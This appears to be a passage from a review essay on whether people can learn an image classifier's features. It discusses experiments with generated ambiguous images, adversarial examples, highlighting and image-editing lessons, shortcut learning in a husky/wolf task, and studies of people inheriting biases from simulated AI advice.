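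Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, come closest to the proposal. They generated images of digits that were ambiguous to neural networks and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. Further training on the whole group's answers raised the networks' accuracy at predicting new answers by about 20 percentage points. Training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people.

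The researchers then fitted networks to 18 people in the laboratory, each of whom had labelled about 500 images. For each of 18 pairs of these people, they generated about 180 images to which the two people's networks assigned different digits. They counted an image as a success if the two people between them chose the two intended digits, in either order. The success rate was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first round of images, but among the successes, each person chose the digit their own network had predicted about 12 points more often.

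A few hundred answers can therefore capture something about an individual, but the effect was modest. These people had all learned to read digits long before the experiment, so the differences between them may have been subtle. A learner who relies on colour could be easier to tell apart from a classifier that relies on gills. However, Wei and colleagues fitted their networks to answers on deliberately ambiguous images. It would be much harder to infer which cue a mushroom learner uses from her answers to ordinary photographs.

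### When the classifier's answer is a quirk

The program makes whatever change raises the disagreement score, whether or not it involves the gills. It might add one of the faint patterns that networks can use but people can't see. The result could be a mushroom that looks like an ordinary brown one with wide gills but that the classifier labels A. A learner who goes by colour and one who goes by gill spacing would both say B, so their answers would not distinguish them.

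In the experiments by Golan and colleagues, images made with two standard networks usually looked meaningless to people. In pilot runs for the photograph experiment, a minority of people rated every category zero unless the image was natural. The researchers therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that an image of this kind exposes a weakness in both models. That conclusion is reasonable for models of human vision, but an image that nobody can interpret gives no evidence of what a learner has learned.

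People are somewhat sensitive to such images. In *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that changes that fooled many networks also influenced people who had little time to look. Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and networks fairer, and limiting people's time is one way to do that, but mushroom learners would normally have longer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine had labelled strange images. Across eight experiments, people picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance.

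Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed those data and ran five more experiments for *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found much weaker and more variable agreement than the earlier work had suggested, and it depended on which images and answer options people saw. For some ways of generating the images, there was no agreement. As in the hotel-review experiment, people were also guessing a machine's label rather than giving their own.

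In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to recognisable photographs also biased people's choices in the same direction as the networks'. They attribute this mainly to people and networks responding to the same statistical properties of natural images. Wei and colleagues cite work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo that, like the L-WISE experiments, found an effect on people only when the changes came from adversarially trained networks. The two findings may differ partly because of how the effect was measured, since a forced choice can reveal a slight bias even when people would never describe the image differently.

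If people lean towards the classifier's label before any lesson, testers could conclude that a learner has picked up the classifier's feature even though the image would have influenced her answer without the lesson.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images and sounds, called model metamers, that produced the same activity at one stage of a network as a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise metamers made from late stages. The metamers that people recognised best tended to be those that other networks also recognised, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect. A classifier could therefore respond to a generated image as it does to a real mushroom with crowded gills, although a person sees no mushroom in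 the image.

### Realistic images can still mislead

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether more natural images would solve the problem. They used an image generator trained on photographs and searched over the 130 numbers that control its output, of which 128 set the appearance and two set the mix of two categories. In each round, the program tried 22 candidates and moved towards the better ones. The search needed only the classifiers' probabilities, so the method could also work on a classifier that testers can use but not inspect.

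The researchers generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, for example about whether an image showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each image. The table shows how well different predictors matched individual people's choices:

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Images made to set it against another network | 49–51% |
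| Each of the four networks | Images made with the other three networks | 65–72% |
| Each of 17 other networks | All images | 61–73% |
| Majority of the other nine people | All images | about 86% |

The first row averages 50% by design, because each image targets two networks that give opposite answers and a person has to agree with one of them. None of the four networks did much better than the others, which is the informative result. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a network that captured people's judgements would have scored about 86% to 88% even on the images that targeted it.

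People largely agreed with each other, so unclear images can't explain the low agreement between people and the target networks. Even when all ten people gave an image the same label, the target networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. The same networks did much better on images that targeted other networks, so a large part of the disagreement was specific to the target. The rest seems to be more general, since the 17 other networks agreed with individual people on 67% of the images on average, while people agreed with each other on 81%.

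If a mushroom learner agreed with the classifier on only half of a set of generated images, that alone would be weak evidence that she relied on a substitute cue. People and networks can disagree this much even when both label ordinary photographs of the same categories well.

### Checking generated items

Testers can at least exclude extreme images from the search. In the 2022 face experiment, Golan, Guo and colleagues kept every dimension of the optimised faces within two standard deviations of the average face. A similar limit would rule out gills so crowded that they look like a solid surface. Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in small steps, and steered each step towards disagreement. For close to 80% of their digit images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits.

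However, a generator can introduce its own bias. If it has learned from photographs in which red caps nearly always go with crowded gills, it may be bad at drawing crowded gills under a brown cap, which is the combination the testers need. Starting from a real photograph avoids some of this bias, but Golan and colleagues warn that people may then respond to whatever remains of the original. Testers could also show learners the original and count only the changes in their answers between the two.

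Testers could check that people can perceive the change by showing both versions to people outside the experiment and asking what differs. If nobody can tell, the item is useless for finding out what a learner has learned. Testers could also run the image through other copies of the classifier, trained on the same data from different random starts. If only the original copy gives the unexpected label, the label is probably a quirk of that copy. But the original may rely on a feature that the other copies don't use, and discarding the image would hide this.

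A comparison group can show whether the items measure what the testers intend. Suppose they tell some people to go by gill spacing and confirm with ordinary conflict items that these people can do it. Here is how some possible results on the generated images would read:

| Informed group's agreement with the classifier | Taught learner's agreement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | The learner relies on something other than gill spacing |
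| 90% | 90% | The learner uses the gills, or a cue that the search did not separate from them |
| 50% | 10% | The images do not properly test the use of gill spacing |

The testers can make this comparison only if they already know which features the classifier uses. If they don't, they can use the generated images to find features to test. If the cap repeatedly turns browner in images where the imitating network's label changes but the classifier's doesn't, colour is worth testing. The testers can then repaint the caps in real photographs and see whether the learner changes her labels. If she doesn't, colour affected the imitating network's labels but not hers.

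## Can teaching lead people to the classifier's own features, including its mistakes?

If red caps nearly always go with crowded gills in a lesson, the teacher can add mushrooms on which the two cues conflict. Four rules fit the 96 ordinary photographs: a mushroom is A if its cap is red, if its gills are crowded, if either is true, or only if both are true. A red mushroom with wide gills, which the classifier labels B, rules out using colour alone and accepting either cue. A brown mushroom with crowded gills, which the classifier labels A, rules out using colour alone and requiring both cues. The teacher needs both kinds of mushroom to leave gill spacing as the only rule that fits.

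Real learners don't drop a rule after one counterexample. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, use a model of the learner that allows for this. She holds one rule at a time and keeps it while it gives the right label. After an error she picks again at random, possibly the same rule, and her chance of picking rule h is proportional to

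P(h) × (the product of 1/(1 + exp(α·|h(x)|)) over the pictures x that h got wrong)

Here P(h) is how likely she was to start with rule h, |h(x)| is how confidently the rule labels picture x, and α is how consistently she follows her rule. Mac Aodha and colleagues set α to 0.5. If |h(x)| is always 1, each mistake multiplies a rule's weight by 0.38.

Suppose that 90% of learners start with colour and 10% with gill spacing, and that they consider no other rules. Ordinary photographs change nothing, because both rules label them correctly. After one crossed photograph, colour has a weight of 0.34 against 0.1 for spacing, so 77% of the learners who made the error go back to colour. The share who still go by colour falls like this:

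| Crossed photographs seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who go by colour | 90% | 70% | 39% | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |

Twenty photographs drawn at random from the batch contain 0.8 crossed ones on average, so a teacher who swaps in five crossed ones makes a large difference, at least in the model.

But these learners had a 10% chance of starting with gill spacing. If that chance is 0, a learner never picks spacing, however many errors she makes. Mac Aodha and colleagues assume that the learner considers the right rule among others, which is a strong assumption because Malhotra and colleagues found cues that people could not learn even with hints. Crossed photographs show a learner that colour is the wrong feature, but they don't show her which feature to use instead.

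### Highlighting part of the picture

Mac Aodha and colleagues tried to supply that second piece of information. They trained a network on reference labels and used it to highlight the parts of each picture that counted most towards the correct category. The highlighting method multiplies the activity of each feature detector in a late layer by its weight for that category, then sums the results at each location. A person sees a picture, chooses a category, and then sees the correct label while the picture alternates with its highlighted version every half second.

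The full method, EXPLAIN, also chooses the pictures. It selects ones that should move learners away from inaccurate rules, resemble the rest of their category, and have crisp highlights. To measure crispness, the program averages −e·ln(e) over the pixels, where e is the strength of the highlight from 0 to 1. The average is 0 if every pixel is fully on or fully off, and 0.35 if every pixel is half on. In the formula for the learner, this term multiplies the weight of every rule equally. It therefore affects which pictures the program picks but doesn't make the simulated learner favour rules about the highlighted part, so the model can't represent a highlight that leads someone to switch from caps to gills.

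The experiment used 2,224 photographs of five butterfly species, 1,125 scans of retinas with one of two conditions or neither, and 717 handwritten examples of three Chinese characters. About 40 people recruited online took part for each combination of task and method. Each person studied 20 pictures and then labelled 20 new ones, drawn at random, without feedback or highlights. These were the average scores:

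| Lesson | Butterflies | Retinas | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Random pictures with highlights | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Chosen pictures without highlights | 65% | 65% | 52% |
| EXPLAIN | 68% | 72% | 46% |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the highlights, which added about 2 points on the butterflies and 12 on each of the other tasks. EXPLAIN did worst on the characters, possibly because its fixed sequence included a very atypical example early. The average rose to 65% when the researchers replaced the network's similarity measure with one based on people's judgements and scored the highlights' clarity by hand.

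All of these scores measure accuracy against reference labels on ordinary test items. The researchers had removed training pictures that the program's best rule got wrong, so the lessons gave people little chance to learn the network's mistakes. The scores also don't show whether people used the highlighted parts. For the Viceroy butterfly, the highlights fell on a black band across the wing. A tester could erase the band from some photographs and see whether people who had seen the highlights changed their answers more often than people who hadn't.

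A learner who looks in the right place may still pick up the wrong property. A highlight on the gills draws her attention away from the cap, but she could conclude that dark gills are a sign of A. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". Someone can know that a network relies on an animal's ears without knowing whether it responds to pointed ears or narrow ones.

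These experiments are especially relevant because people learned from a network's own labels and never saw reference labels. Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants. In each of three rounds, they studied five pictures with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures. While studying, some groups saw one of six standard kinds of highlight, one group saw highlights unrelated to the network, and one saw none. Nobody saw highlights while predicting.

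In one task, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by shape. Averaged over the three tests, label agreement was 75% without highlights and 85% with the best kind of highlight. In another task, the network distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. Agreement averaged 60% without highlights and between 54% and 60% with them, and no kind improved it significantly.

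Colin and colleagues found that highlights helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike, as they did for the foxes. This fits the "where" and "what" explanation, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Highlights that scored better on a standard automated test of faithfulness to the network were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less, so a teacher can't rely on that test to choose a highlight that will lead people to the network's feature.

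### Editing a picture until its category changes

An edited picture can show what to look for as well as where. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, turn a picture from one category into the other while keeping the rest of it as similar as possible. They first convert every picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, the network that learned from photographs and captions. They then change a picture's list, c, to

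ĉ = c + ω·(average list for the new category − average list for the old one)

where ω sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model redraws the picture from ĉ. It starts from noise recovered from the original, which preserves details such as the pose of a butterfly.

The researchers taught people to distinguish Monarch from Viceroy butterflies, and two kinds of simulated black hole, known as MAD and SANE, for which experts had no established visual description. Three groups of ten student volunteers studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 pictures. One group saw only labelled pictures. The other two spent a minute on those and two minutes on videos in which a picture changed category, made with either DIFFusion or the best competing method. The table shows average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets:

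| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Edits by the competing method | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| DIFFusion edits | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

The gains are large and statistically significant, though each group had only ten people. On butterflies, the competing method's edits changed the label given by a set of test classifiers every time, as DIFFusion's did, but people learned no more from the competing method's edits than from ordinary pictures. According to Chiquier and colleagues, the competing methods missed the line across the Viceroy's wing. An edit can therefore change a classifier's label without showing people a difference they can use.

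The study measured accuracy against reference labels, so it can't show which differences people learned. When a Monarch became a Viceroy, it gained the line, but its head also shrank and lost some of its dots, and other dots became more like scales. A learner could have relied on any of these changes.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the categories. When Chiquier and colleagues edited pictures of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in humid places, the backgrounds changed more than the plants. In another test, edits that turned dachshunds into corgis changed the dogs more than the jungle or desert behind them. The researchers consider this sensitivity a limitation, but also a way to find biases in a collection of pictures.

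The mushroom batch shows why the problem arises. If red caps and crowded gills score +1, and brown caps and wide gills score −1, the average gill score is +1 in category A and −1 in B, a difference of 2. Red caps make up 48 of the 50 mushrooms in A and two of the 50 in B, so the average colour scores are +0.92 and −0.92, a difference of 1.84. An edit based on these averages would change the caps almost as much as the gills, even though the classifier ignores colour. Using the classifier's own labels doesn't prevent this, since the batch already does. Taking the averages from a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of cap colour and gill spacing would prevent it, because colour would then have the same average in both categories.

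L-WISE comes closer to a particular network's features because it changes pictures to raise that network's score. But those changes can also affect several features at once. A teacher can check an edit by making each change separately and running the classifier on the results. If only the change to the gills alters the label, the lesson should use edits that don't change the caps.

### Warning people about competing cues

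A teacher who doesn't know which cue a learner will prefer can still warn her that learning one cue may keep her from learning another. In category-learning experiments by Lau and colleagues in 2020, such warnings reduced this effect, called overshadowing, but did not remove it.

It isn't clear how general overshadowing is in category learning. Alcala, Prados and Urcelay (2023) cite work by Lau and colleagues as an example, but also describe an experiment by Murphy and Dunsmoor in which a striking, unpleasant feature did not reduce learning about other features. Jentink (2023), in *Cue Competition and Feature Representation in a Category Learning Task*, describes related work by Murphy and colleagues as suggesting that such a feature can improve learning about the rest.

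Even if a warning led the mushroom learner to notice that both colour and spacing predict the label, she would still have to guess which one the classifier uses. Overshadowing experiments usually measure what people know about the weaker cue, not whether they follow it. The warning would work better with a few crossed photographs, because she would already have spacing in mind when colour failed to predict the label.

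### When the classifier uses a shortcut

In the examples so far, the classifier relied on a feature worth learning. In their third task, Colin and colleagues used a network that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. They chose pictures so that the network mislabelled about half of them. A person who correctly identified the animals would therefore agree with the network only about half the time.

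The lesson worked much like a set of crossed photographs, because the animal and the background often pointed to different labels. These were the rates of agreement with the network after 5, 10 and 15 examples:

| Help during the lessons | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 66% | 63% |
| Highlights unrelated to the network | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 69% | 75% | 78% |
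| Grad-CAM highlights | 78% | 86% | 84% |

Without highlights, people did only a little better than they would have by just recognising the animals, although a third of the examples would have been enough to show that the animal was a poor guide. Breaking a correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that people will find the other cue, at least within 15 examples. With Grad-CAM highlights, a standard kind, most people seem to have found it. Unrelated highlights didn't help, so Grad-CAM's advantage didn't come merely from giving people something extra to look at.

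Highlights probably worked here and failed for the foxes because here people needed to know little more than where to look. Once they see that the network relies on the ground, they can easily notice that the ground is white in one category and green in the other.

The animal and the background often suggested different labels in this task, so people's agreement with the network's labels is also evidence about which feature they used. Nobody could have reached 84% by looking only at the animal. But people could have used something that accompanies snow, such as the picture's overall brightness, and the test would not have revealed it. They were predicting the network's labels, not giving their own, so the result shows what they knew about the network, while they presumably still knew what a husky looks like.

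### Making a system's errors after its advice stops

People can also take on a system's mistakes when nobody has asked them to imitate it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. They told participants the correct rule at the start. For half, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and for the rest the colours were reversed. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule.

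Some participants then saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it. The advice was correct for most samples, but it wrongly called every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones positive (under the first version of the rule). Later, people worked without the advice. Nobody received feedback on their diagnoses in either phase.

Two of the three experiments tested what happened after the advice stopped. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the 40/60 samples:

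| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Advice, then none (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | No advice in either phase (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | Advice, then none (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No advice, then advice (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

People made almost no errors on the other kinds of sample, with or without advice. They knew the rule and could apply it, so the advice is the likely cause of the errors on the 40/60 samples. Many people followed the advice even though 58% of the advised group in the second experiment, and 81% of all participants in the third, said they had noticed mistakes in it. Practising alone first did not protect people from these errors.

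People's error rates in the third experiment varied widely around the average. If everyone had had the same 33% chance of error on each of the ten samples in the second phase, the standard deviation would have been about 15 percentage points. It was 38, so some people must have copied many more of the errors than others did.

The 40/60 samples work like conflict items, because the rule people had learned and the rule implied by the advice label them differently. Someone could match all of the advice by calling a sample positive whenever more than about 35% of its cells were dark. They would still be relying on the share of dark cells, but with a different cutoff, and concept alignment depends on both the feature and the cutoff.

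To test how far the bias spread, Vicente and Matute included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind for which people had never received advice. Someone using the lower cutoff would call all five positive, while someone using the original rule would have to guess. In the third experiment, people who had already received advice gave an average of 3.7 answers in the biased direction, compared with 2.7 for those who had not. In the second, the averages were 2.9 and 2.2. This suggests that some people had learned something more general than a label for one kind of sample, but the averages are well below the five expected if everyone had adopted the new cutoff.

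Vicente and Matute also consider whether people needed time to start examining the samples closely again. The drop in the error rate from 35% to 18% in the second experiment is compatible with that explanation. In the third experiment, the error rate did not fall significantly when the advice stopped, which they take as a sign that people had learned from the advice.

The experiments don't show that people would discover a real classifier's feature, because the participants knew the correct rule from the start and the system was simulated. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues that comes closer. Clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the criteria the model relied on. This is an interpretation of a single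 group, and the study didn't test which features the clinicians used. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* similarly reports that people in several domains became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased systems.

Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments tested whether warnings about the system would help. In the first, 175 students did the tissue task, and the researchers told one group that 20% of the advice was wrong, another that 80% was correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. Their error rates on the 40/60 samples were:

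| Information about the advice | With advice | After the advice stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

The two messages mean the same thing, but only the one about errors gave a significant improvement over no information, and only in the second half of the advised phase. After the advice stopped, the groups did not differ significantly in direct comparisons, and the warning did not significantly change answers to the ambiguous samples. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias that people acquired. In a third, people who received both the warning and the advice still made more errors than people who had worked without advice.

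### Agreeing with the model or being right

Whether these errors count as a failure depends on why someone is learning. A person who checks the husky network before a company uses it needs to predict its mistakes, so she should predict "wolf" for a husky on snow. If she wants to recognise the animals herself, she should answer "husky". The same answer can't serve both purposes when the network is wrong.

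Suppose someone agrees with the network on 84% of the pictures it gets right and 84% of those it gets wrong. If she gave the same answers when asked to name the animal, she would be right about 84% of the first kind and 16% of the second. With equal numbers of each, her accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. Judged by accuracy alone, she would seem to have learned nothing, even though her answers match the network's labels very well.

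A teacher who wants people to predict the network would label a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf", as the network does, while one who wants them to recognise huskies would label it "husky". If the lesson contained only wolves on snow and huskies on grass, both teachers would use identical labels, and neither could control whether people learned to go by the animal or the background. Both therefore need photographs that break this pattern, such as huskies on snow.

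Some people, such as doctors who work with a diagnostic model, need to know when the model is likely to be wrong without making the same mistakes themselves. For each conflict item, testers could ask a doctor what the model will predict and what the patient has. If she gives the model's diagnosis both times, she may have adopted its shortcut. If she gives the correct diagnosis both times, she doesn't know the model's weakness. Many of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the advice was wrong and still made some of the same errors later, so testers need the second question even when she predicts the model's errors correctly.

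People who hope to learn something new from a model may not know whether a feature it uses is a shortcut. One example is the length of DNA fragments in Goodfire's Alzheimer's model. To find out whether fragment length is a sign of the disease itself, a researcher would need samples that other laboratories had collected and handled differently, with diagnoses that didn't depend on the model.

The mushroom learner faces the same uncertainty if she learns to go by gills. When she and the classifier give the same label, comparing their labels can't reveal an error. But suppose she still goes by caps, and a mycologist tests the DNA of the mushrooms she and the classifier label differently. If the gills match the species, she should change her rule. If the caps do, teaching her to agree with the classifier would have made her worse at identifying mushrooms.
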